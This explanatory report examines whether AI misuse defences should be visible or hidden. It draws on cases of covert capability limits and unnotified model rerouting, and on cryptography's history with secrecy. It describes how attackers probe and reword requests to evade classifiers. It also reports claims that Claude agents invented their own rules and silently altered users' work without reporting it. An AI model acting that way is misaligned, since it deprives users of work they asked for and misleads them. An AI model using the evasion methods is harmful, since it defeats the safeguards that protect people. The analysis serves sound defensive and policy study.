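# Should AI misuse defences reveal themselves or stay hidden from attackers?

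## What does it mean for a misuse defence to be visible or hidden?

Misuse of an AI model means a person using it to cause harm or break its provider's rules, for example by having a chatbot write malware, running a romance scam with it, or copying its abilities into a competing product. The term doesn't cover harm that a model causes unprompted. Providers such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) run many defences against misuse at once, and they choose how much each one reveals to the affected user. A defence is visible if the user learns that it has acted, for example through a refusal, an error code or a notice, and hidden if the user gets no such signal, even if the provider has publicly announced that the defence exists.

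### Who misuses models, and what stands in the way

Some people who run into these defences are just curious about what a model will refuse, while others have businesses that depend on misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an app studio that operated more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of over 20 dating apps and reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. OpenAI banned a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

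State groups use the same products. One operator, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security software had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware whenever it was detected. OpenAI has also closed accounts behind Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Rival developers try to copy the model itself by collecting its answers in bulk and training their own models on them. This technique, called distillation, is legitimate with permission but otherwise breaks the rules. Anthropic attributes 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

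Several layers of defence stand between these people and what they want. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) starts with written rules and with training that teaches the model to decline requests that break them. A model can still misjudge a request, or a user can persuade it to comply, so providers add classifiers, which are programs that score a request, an answer or an account for signs of misuse and trigger a response when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two classifiers used in sequence for cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5. The first is a probe that screens all traffic using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A separate language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation.

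Instead of blocking a flagged request, a provider can use a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Fable 5. OpenAI did it with its coding tool Codex, sending high-risk requests to the older GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). When a classifier suspects misuse such as spam or malware, Anthropic can also steer the answer by adding instructions to the hidden text that precedes every conversation. Its description of steering doesn't mention telling the user.

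Other checks apply to accounts, because some misuse looks harmless one message at a time. Anthropic summarises conversations and searches the summaries for patterns such as an automated influence campaign. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged conversations in context and decide whether to ban the user, and the company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Providers also loosen the controls for people they have vetted. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Safeguards Analysis* counts this vetted access as a safeguard.

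All of these layers produce false positives, wrongly flagging legitimate users or requests as misuse. Anthropic acknowledged prioritising robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, leaving precision for later, and its *Usage Policy* warns that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation. It is hard to tell from published figures how common these mistakes are. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The reversals amount to about 3% of appeals and roughly 0.1% of bans, but they include only mistakes that users noticed and successfully appealed.

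Correctly flagging misuse can also fail to stop it, because the misuse may move to another account, model or target. This is called displacement. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second pool. Employees of another Chinese developer, Zhipu, gave up on Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and to a competitor's, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Displacement may still leave the defender better off. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains ended up using Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given mostly clerical help.

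### Five things a provider can hide

"Hidden" sounds like a single property, but a provider can keep five separate things from a user, in almost any combination.

A company can hide that a defence exists at all. Large AI companies rarely do this for broad monitoring. Anthropic, for example, states publicly that it monitors use and may warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate an account.

A defence can hide what it forbids. Anthropic publishes long lists of banned uses, and its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* names exploit generation and penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security) among the requests that can trigger a fallback. But the message a user sees may be much less specific. OpenAI has used "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which identifies the subject, and "This content can't be shown",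 which doesn't. Ban notices can be just as vague. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes a firm, Belo, whose 60 employees lost access after an email that cited the usage policy but no particular rule.

A provider can hide how its defence detects misuse. Even forthcoming providers give only an outline. Anthropic has described its two-stage design and said that its checks cover files and search results as well as typed messages, but it refers to "account trust signals" without listing them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions "defined thresholds" but gives no numbers. Official guidance allows for this. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to document their safeguards, but accepts that not everyone involved needs every detail.

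A provider can hide that a defence has acted in a particular case. Much account monitoring works this way, with the provider publishing the practice but not notifying the users it flags. Such a defence is announced but unsignalled. For instance, Anthropic has disclosed that it runs more powerful classifiers offline to search for attempts to defeat its safeguards.

Finally, the company can hide some or all of what the defence did. A user whose account is closed may not learn whether the company also reported the case to the police or to other AI companies.

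The same defence can differ on these points depending on where the user meets it. According to Notebookcheck, when the safety checks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flag an action in ChatGPT, the user gets a request to review it before anything continues; when they flag one in the API, which developers' own software uses, the task simply stops.

The table places seven common responses on the five points, including three that need defining. Delayed enforcement means waiting between detecting misuse and acting on it, so that the attacker cannot tell what gave them away. Silent degradation means deliberately giving a flagged user a worse answer without telling them. A decoy answer is a false but plausible answer that a suspected attacker receives instead of a refusal. Similar, older techniques in network security are honeypots, which are fake targets, and tarpits, which waste an intruder's time.

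| Response | That the defence exists | What it forbids | How it detects | That it acted in this case | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | Known | Category known | Mostly hidden | Known | Known |
| Vague refusal | Known | Hidden at the time | Mostly hidden | Known | Known |
| Notified fallback | Known | Category known | Mostly hidden | Known | Known, including which model answered |
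| Unannounced monitoring | Often known in general | Often known in general | Mostly hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Delayed enforcement | Often known in general | Often known in general | Mostly hidden | Hidden until the ban | Known after the ban |
| Silent degradation | Provider's choice | Provider's choice | Mostly hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Decoy answer | Provider's choice | Provider's choice | Mostly hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

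These are typical forms, and the distinctions between them are less clear in real cases. "Unannounced" in the fourth row means unannounced to the individual user, not to the public. Silent degradation and decoy answers have the same entries in the table, but they differ in an important way, because silent degradation withholds help while a decoy answer replaces it with something false.

A delay alone doesn't make enforcement hidden either. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks* for GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly crosses high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email giving the reason, and usually has seven days before it loses access. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process closer to hidden enforcement, in which investigators study the activity and try to identify the people behind it before they ban the accounts. For distillation, though, the reason Anthropic gives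 is to act against a whole organisation at once, rather than to conceal how the activity was detected.

### One request through two versions of a defence

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5 to turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. The probe flags the activations, the second classifier confirms the flag, and Fable 5 does not complete the exploit.

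In the visible version, which is how Anthropic set up the model's cybersecurity safeguard at its release in June 2026, a user of the app gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch. A developer using the API gets, by default, a block and a structured category for the refusal. (Anthropic's first safeguard against the use of Fable 5 to build rival models did not work by this kind of fallback, and the company changed it within two days.)

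An attacker now knows that the request was caught and under which category. The exact trigger remains unclear, especially in a long job. When Anthropic ran 410 lengthy exploit-writing attempts, the safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. The attacker can still reword the request and see whether the notice comes back. Doing this many times to learn what a defence catches is called probing. Providers can make probing more expensive by charging for refusals. Anthropic charges for certain refusals by its newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but it doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before any output.

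Suppose the same request comes from a penetration tester whose client has agreed to the work. The tester knows that a weaker model wrote the answer and can rely on it less, send feedback, or look for a vetted-access programme. Anthropic knows that its classifier flagged the request and can watch what the user does next, and the tester may tell it that the flag was a mistake. If the user is instead an attacker who moves to another provider, Anthropic can't see what they do there.

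A hypothetical hidden version, called silent degradation, would keep the probe, the classifier and the switch to Opus 4.8, but drop the notice and present Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's own.

The attacker now has an exploit that probably doesn't work, and can't tell whether the task was too hard or somebody is interfering. One failure is little evidence either way, but several might be enough to tell, because the gap between the two models is large. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, the unguarded version of Fable 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If each attempt were independent and about as hard as those in the test, Fable 5 would fail three times in a row about 0.2% of the time and Opus 4.8 about 76% of the time. So an attacker who knows roughly what the model can do, and who can run the code to check it, need not remain unsure for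 long. The doubt would last longer where checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

The penetration tester is worse informed than before. With no sign that there is anything to appeal, the tester may conclude that Fable 5 is poor at this work or, more seriously, that the client's browser is safer than it is. Anthropic may learn more from users who suspect nothing, since they may carry on and reveal targets, tools and other accounts. But it loses its most direct source of information on false positives, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about.

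The following sections apply three tests from this comparison to the cases and older evidence. Attacker adaptation is how quickly and easily attackers get around a defence once it has acted on them, including by moving elsewhere. Harm to people wrongly flagged depends on how many there are, what the response does to them, and whether they can find out and object. Intelligence gained is what defenders learn about the attackers and about errors in their own systems.

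## What happened when AI companies acted on users without telling them?

In 2026, two leading AI companies gave some users weaker help than they had asked for without telling them at the time. In February, OpenAI sent some users' requests for a new coding model to an older one. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model less effective at certain work while it kept answering as usual. Both companies had disclosed the practice in a system card, the document where a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, so both defences were announced but unsignalled. Users still objected, and both companies later added notices.

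### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Section 1.5 described new safeguards in four areas. In cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, Anthropic switched the request to another model and told the user. The fourth area was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would not switch to another model for these requests, and that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reproduced the passage after Jonathon Ready drew attention to it.

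Anthropic gave the pace of AI development as its reason. It feared helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that without a technical barrier, those most willing to break the ban would get the most help.

Anthropic gave three examples of how the safeguard could limit the model:

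- **Prompt modification** adds hidden instructions to the text that the model receives, for instance to keep an answer general.
- **Steering vectors** change the computation. The provider adds a fixed list of numbers *v* to the model's activations *h* at some point in the network, so that the model carries on from *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push. Researchers often find *v* by comparing the activations that two contrasting sets of texts produce, such as detailed and vague answers.
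- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In one common form, a large weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices containing far fewer numbers. A provider could load such an add-on only for flagged requests, and could train it to make the model worse at one subject.

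Any of these can be mild or drastic. Unlike the fallback for cybersecurity and biology, they all leave the user with an answer from Fable 5 under its own name. Without notice, the user's only clue would have been the quality of the answer, compared with a guess at what Fable 5 could normally do.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been much larger. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their traffic. If they each sent ten times the average, it would have affected about 3%. The Decoder reported that the notified fallbacks left more than 95% of sessions unaffected, so they could have affected up to 5%. That figure and the 0.03% estimate count different things and concern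 different subjects, so the gap between them can't all be attributed to hiding.

### Objections and reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell them that it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, found it appalling to have access to the best models "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its answers about chip design to slow down research.

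Some critics came from the AI safety community or policy circles. Dean Ball, a former adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This charge was hard to rebut because Anthropic was degrading its product for people who might be building a competitor, which gave it a commercial motive as well as a safety one, and outsiders couldn't inspect which requests it had flagged.

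Other objections would have applied to a visible safeguard too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Howard thought the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Howard proposed instead that the leading laboratory stop using its best model for frontier AI work while everyone else keeps access. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the policy by imagining a Claude that becomes "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. That goes further than what Anthropic had described. Its examples all concerned building large models, and it expected no effect on the vast majority of coding work. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not have ruled out the safeguard as a cause.

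Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. It told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from the company's account for developers. Anthropic said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and so release the model sooner "with very few false positives".

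The reasoning behind this is sound but incomplete. If users can see which wordings get through, a classifier has to catch rewordings as well as the original request, and broadening it this way also blocks more innocent users. Fable 5's visible safeguards were already drawing complaints about overblocking. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

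The argument has two weaknesses, though. A hidden safeguard may make fewer mistakes, but Anthropic would have had to find them through its own tests and reviews, without reports from the people affected. The company had also given up part of the secrecy by disclosing the safeguard in the system card. Rival developers who read the card knew to look for weakened answers. As builders of language models, they were also unusually well equipped to measure whether one was underperforming. It is unknown whether they would have found out quickly. The safeguard lasted about two days, and neither Anthropic nor its critics produced evidence that it had slowed a rival down.

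Outsiders might never have learned of the safeguard if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it, so the company faced a backlash for its openness as well as its secrecy. This gives a company that cares only about avoiding embarrassment an incentive to stay quiet, though doing so is risky because employees and careful testers can expose a secret policy.

### What replaced it

Fortune (2026) observed that the critics had at least got the visibility they wanted. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop, and Howard's complaint about unequal access still applied. In a version of the system card dated 11 June, Anthropic replaced the description of the hidden safeguard with one of a fallback, but kept a discussion of what the original might have meant for the model's welfare. Flagged requests are now handled like cybersecurity ones. The apps switch to an Opus model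 and notify the user, while the API by default blocks the request and states the category. API developers can also program their own handling of the block or opt in to an automatic switch, which the API response then records. In some other Claude interfaces, customers can't turn off the automatic switch, but the software issues an event each time it happens.

The API category for these refusals is "frontier_llm". Anthropic concedes in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them. It had warned users in its apology that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

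The problem may have been smaller than that warning suggested. According to Anthropic, frontier LLM development was among the three categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the others as distillation and biology, where the company had announced an update to cut mistakes. The ranking compares only visible classifiers, so it can't establish whether the hidden version would have made fewer errors, but it suggests that a visible safeguard in this area need not be unusually error-prone.

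Anthropic also charges for "frontier_llm" refusals, as it does for biology refusals. Anyone testing thousands of wordings now gets clear feedback but pays for each attempt. An innocent researcher whose request the classifier wrongly flags also pays, but a few mistaken refusals should cost much less than a systematic search.

### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

Five months later, on 24 November, Pietro Schirano, a developer who had once done contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models will "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine-learning research. He had built a tool to send such work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon instead. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that the company doesn't "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while the model is answering users. *One AI Company's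 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) covers the dispute, which others also joined.

More accusations came on 27 November. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) described how a developer called Astropulse had posted a comparison of two models, one trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision and the other trained by Google's Gemini Neon for only 4,000. Astropulse had also asked Gemini to audit other projects, and Gemini reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow down the developer's tools. A discussion of the claims on the forum Hacker News passed 600 points.

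One complaint had little to do with AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, was using Claude to build filters for race and IQ. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

Arbus replied that Friday that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that some of the alarm came from screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card. Arbus called the hidden safeguard of June a mistake and said that since its withdrawal, such safeguards had either visibly blocked a request or switched models with a notice. Arbus suspected that many of the recent reports stemmed from what Anthropic calls "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly, even where they conflict with what the user wants. According to Arbus, Opus 5.5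 had the same problem, although Anthropic had not limited that model's research skills. Arbus asked users to send in the IDs of affected sessions and suggested telling Claude to list its self-made rules and delete the unnecessary ones.

Anthropic did acknowledge a deliberate limit on the newer model, Fable 5.2. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which the company said it had held back certain research skills during training. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in optimising kernels (the low-level code that runs on AI chips) and improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic said that it doesn't alter these skills while the model is serving users, and that the change didn't affect agentic coding or traditional machine-learning research. For a small set of topics, including kernels for some unusual chips, Fable 5.2 also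 visibly falls back to Opus 5.

With a limit of this kind, everyone gets the same model, whereas the June safeguard used a classifier to pick out suspects. A user can't bypass the limit by rewording a request, because the model lacks the skill. Legitimate engineers lose the skill along with Anthropic's rivals. They can at least plan around a limit that the company has announced, and KIberblick advised its readers not to pay extra for Fable 5.2 if they wanted it for kernels or model architecture.

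From the outside, however, disappointing code can look the same whether the cause is an overcautious agent, a skill limited in training or a secret intervention. Each cause should leave a different pattern. Overcaution should appear in long tasks on any subject, and in Opus 5.5 as well. A training limit should affect all users in a few specialised areas. A secret intervention would probably make the same model do worse on a task that looks like frontier research than on an equivalent task disguised as something else. Repeated trials that test for these patterns, with the full logs published, could help separate the three.

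Nobody had published such a test by the end of November. KIberblick found no independent investigation, only individual reports, some of which used a competitor's model as the judge. Breunig had seen screenshots and hearsay but no complete logs or repeatable experiments. One benchmark ranked Fable 5.2 below Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at AI development, but Anthropic's announced training limit could explain that. Claude's own admissions are also weak evidence because, as Breunig notes, a model will usually apologise to an angry user even when it made a good choice.

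Breunig had also run into silent changes during a series of unusual experiments, in which a passing remark could lead Claude to alter several variables in the next run without mentioning it. GPT and GLM models had similar problems, as did models with their guardrails removed. Written instructions on scientific method largely fixed the problem. This supports Anthropic's account, since a safeguard aimed at competitors wouldn't explain the same fault in other companies' models. Kozloski's evidence also partly fits overcaution. In Kozloski's account, the agent seemed to agree to a race policy, then removed it under a rule of its own without reporting it. That may not be sabotage, but the user still received altered work without notice.

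Without surveys or customer figures from before and after June, nobody can tell how common the distrust is or how much the events of that month contributed to it. Breunig believes that people working at the cutting edge of AI have little trust in Anthropic, largely because of the hidden safeguard. The old screenshots are the most direct sign of a connection, since people in November were using a policy that Anthropic had dropped after two days as evidence about a different model. But these are the views of a vocal group. Anthropic had also faced complaints earlier in the year about quiet changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, and a real limit on research skills would have annoyed some researchers even if the company had never hidden anything.

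The events of June clearly made Anthropic's denials harder to accept. Users who see a notice know that a safeguard has acted, but they can infer from the absence of a notice that nothing has interfered only if the company always gives one. Once Anthropic had said that it would sometimes act without notice, a user who got a bad answer and no notice had to take the company's word that the policy had ended.

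### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users

OpenAI had dealt with a related problem four months before Fable 5, with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, said OpenAI planned to route "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". A fast classifier picked out content about cybersecurity, and a second model judged how dangerous it was. People who often did high-risk work would have to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep the model's full abilities.

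OpenAI expected mistakes. It had tested the second model on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline requests and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. The monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, but about 63% of its flags were wrong. For the model's answers, it caught 88.8%, and about 76% of its flags were wrong. These figures don't give the error rates for everyday use, which also depend on how rare genuine misuse is. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch as much dangerous activity as possible, even though this lowered precision. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, it warned developers and security professionals that the checks might affect them while it adjusted the system.

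OpenAI did not notify some users when it rerouted their requests to a different model. On 12 February a paying customer noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer switched on detailed logging and posted the result to Hacker News under the heading *Ask HN* (2026). The completed response was labelled as coming from a version of GPT-5.2, although the customer had been using GPT-5.3-Codex. The customer later reported that the rerouting had come back even after they completed an identity check. Another user complained in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the company was taking access away through "false triggers about cybersecurity".

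These individual complaints can't show how many people OpenAI rerouted or how many of them it had wrongly flagged. The log is better evidence than the later accusations against Claude, because it records which model answered. It also shows that not telling users gave little protection against attackers. A customer who was only trying to find out why responses were slow one afternoon discovered the substitution with ordinary logging, and an attacker could have done the same. Anthropic's safeguard in Fable 5 would not have shown up in a log like this, because the model's name would not have changed.

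OpenAI may never have intended to hide the switch from users. The forum post includes what appears to be a company statement that it planned notifications in all versions of Codex, telling users about the rerouting and linking to Trusted Access. By 30 April, when Vaughan described the system, users saw a notice in the app or the command-line tool, and developers could check the model's name in the API's response logs. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all its requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. The notices arrived within eleven weeks of the February log, whereas Anthropic had announced its change a day after launch.

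By late 2026, OpenAI's users could find out in several ways that a safeguard had acted. The help page for Daybreak, OpenAI's current name for its trusted-access programme, lists messages saying that OpenAI has temporarily limited access or sent a request to a fallback model. Codex can also display a notice during an extra safety check and, according to OpenAI, offer a retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. Because the user chooses this fallback, it doesn't come as a surprise.

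API users see a restriction as an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to a model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can restrict only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain can also get the error on single requests, sometimes halfway through an answer.

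People who think OpenAI has made a mistake can contact its support staff, and API customers can ask for access back before the seven-day restriction ends. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice doesn't in itself mean OpenAI has found a violation, and invites them to rate the response or report repeated blocks. Because blocked users see a message, OpenAI can ask them to include its exact text, the time and the request's identifier in their report.

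Even so, OpenAI's support staff can't give details of the checks behind a failed identity check for Daybreak or overturn the result. Safeguards may still block, slow or reroute requests from customers who pass.

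## What does an attacker learn from a defence they can see?

Anthropic hid its June safeguard because people can probe a visible one. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum essay written the day after the launch, dismissed this as "security by obscurity, which, as everyone knows, isn't security". The term, more often "security through obscurity", describes a system that is safe only while its opponents don't know how it works. Computer security specialists mostly use it as an insult, but armies hide their minefields and aren't expected to disclose where the mines are. The insult comes from cryptography, where there are good reasons for it, but only some of those reasons apply to an AI service.

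### Why cipher designers assume the enemy knows the system

In 1883 the French army encrypted messages with a code dictionary, a book that replaced words and phrases with numbers or groups of letters. Because the book had to stay secret, in practice only the most senior commanders had it. If many officers had carried it, the enemy might have captured a copy in any engagement. In *La cryptographie militaire*, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs told the army to give up secret methods and adopt one that its schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy.

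Kerckhoffs set six requirements for such a cipher. The second, in the translation *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* gives, is that the system should not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". By this he meant that the tables, books and machines should not need to be secret. The key, a short word or number that sets the cipher up for particular correspondents, must still stay secret. Under the third requirement, the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. Under the other four, the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, work by telegraph, need only one person to carry and operate it, and be easy to use.

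Cryptographers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, combines it with the third requirement into the rule that any security system should have few secrets, all easy to replace, because every secret can leak. An army that loses a key can agree on another, but if it loses its code dictionary, it has to compile, print and distribute a new one.

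Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage and said nobody should count on it amid the upheavals of a long campaign. He also made an exception for ciphers that a few people use for a short time, where he thought many ingenious tricks would be good enough.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Shannon made the principle a working assumption: "the enemy knows the system being used". He considered this pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

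Even with a secret key, a cipher can be weak if an attacker can tell when a guess is partly right. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, so it has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English leave essentially one solution. Kerckhoffs showed how a codebreaker can find it. The most common symbol in a French message probably stands for *e*. A three-letter word that begins and ends with *e* must then be *été*, which reveals *t*, and each correct guess makes the next one easier. A good modern cipher prevents this because a key that is almost right produces nonsense, just as a completely wrong key does.

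Shannon's theory doesn't cover "concealment systems", such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message. He considered them mainly a psychological problem. A defence that hides its own action is more like invisible ink than a cipher, so Shannon's maxim can't settle whether it works.

### Why a misuse classifier has no key

A cipher designer can publish everything except the key because only the key distinguishes authorised readers from attackers. A misuse classifier has no key, and its secret is instead where it draws the line between requests it flags and requests it allows. Anyone who knew exactly where that line was could write a request that stayed just on the permitted side.

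Providers can't replace a classifier's boundary as easily as an army replaces a cipher key. A new boundary requires training data and testing, and will probably bring more complaints about false positives. Unlike a new key, which is independent of the old one, it also has to stay close to the previous boundary, because the same requests are still dangerous. A wording that got past the old classifier therefore has a fair chance of getting past its replacement.

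An attacker needs to find only one gap in the defence, not map its whole boundary. Searching for that gap is more like Kerckhoffs's work on the substitution cipher than like attacking a modern cipher, because an attempt that nearly works can suggest what to try next.

Vetted access is the part of a provider's defences most like a cryptographic key. The provider can tell everyone how the programme works. Each credential is small, and the provider can cancel a leaked one without affecting the others.

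Some of Kerckhoffs's advice still applies to classifiers. Employees change jobs and customers talk to each other, so a provider should expect outsiders to work out roughly how its defences operate, and shouldn't rely on a single classifier that becomes useless when they do. Describing the general design, as Anthropic has done with its two-stage checks, probably helps attackers little. Releasing the classifier itself would help them a great deal, because they could then test requests on their own computers as often as they liked, without the provider seeing.

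Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions about openness from computer security. They argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Other fields have weaknesses with no easy and complete fix. Although they were writing about publishing research, they noted that attackers can use knowledge of a detection system's design to evade it. A classifier that misses some dangerous wordings is hard to fix completely, although the provider can install any improvement for every user at once.

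### How often attackers can try, learn and share

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, tried to explain why soldiers and cryptographers give opposite advice about secrecy. He used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but if that trespasser gets away, it won't catch them again, and if they tell their friends, it won't catch them either. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share it.

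Computer attackers usually do well on all of these. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them booby-trapped to freeze it permanently. An attacker with only one copy would be reckless to try, but one with many copies can work through all twelve without losing anything that matters. They can then post the answer online, much as video game players publish the way past a difficult level.

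A defender can regain some of the advantage of surprise by changing the defence between attacks. Swire suggested moving the pits at random, changing passwords regularly and shipping software in many slightly different versions. An AI provider could likewise vary its classifiers over time or between accounts, so that wording that once got past them stops working. This would also annoy legitimate customers, whose software might work one day and be blocked the next. Swire recognised this burden and advised changing a defence only where the benefit exceeds it.

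Surveillance is an exception because, unlike a pit, a hidden camera doesn't reveal itself to the people it catches. They can walk past it repeatedly and learn nothing unless the owner publishes the pictures. Acting on what the camera shows also risks giving it away. To hide that they had read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, British codebreakers in the First World War made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. Banning an account can also reveal that it was being monitored, which is one reason some companies delay bans.

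The table applies Swire's three conditions to the pit, to ordinary software and to three ways of running an AI service.

| Defence | How often attackers can try | What an attempt teaches them | What they can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered pit | Rarely, and at great risk | Where the pit is, if they survive | Its location, if they can reach their allies |
| Traps in mass-market software | Without limit, on their own copies | Whether the attack worked | A recipe that works on every copy |
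| AI service with visible refusals | Cheaply, until the provider bans them | Whether the request got through | Wordings that work until the provider closes the gap |
| AI service with silent degradation | Cheaply, until the provider bans them | Only what they can tell from the answer | Suspicions, or wordings they have checked |
| AI service with silent monitoring | Cheaply, until the provider bans them | Almost nothing until the provider acts | Guesses about what led to a ban |

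AI services differ most from ordinary software in how many attempts an attacker can make. In the mailing-list exchange *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's booby traps, arguing that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. Models like Claude and ChatGPT run on their providers' systems, so the provider can count attempts, charge for them and close the account. Attackers respond by opening more accounts, thousands of them in some of the cases above, which weakens the limit but doesn't remove it. Aitel's objection applies fully to models that anyone can download.

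Sharing also works against the provider. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster. A wording that defeats a classifier could spread just as quickly. But an AI provider that finds the wording on a forum can block it for everybody, whereas a software patch doesn't protect everybody until millions of people have installed it.

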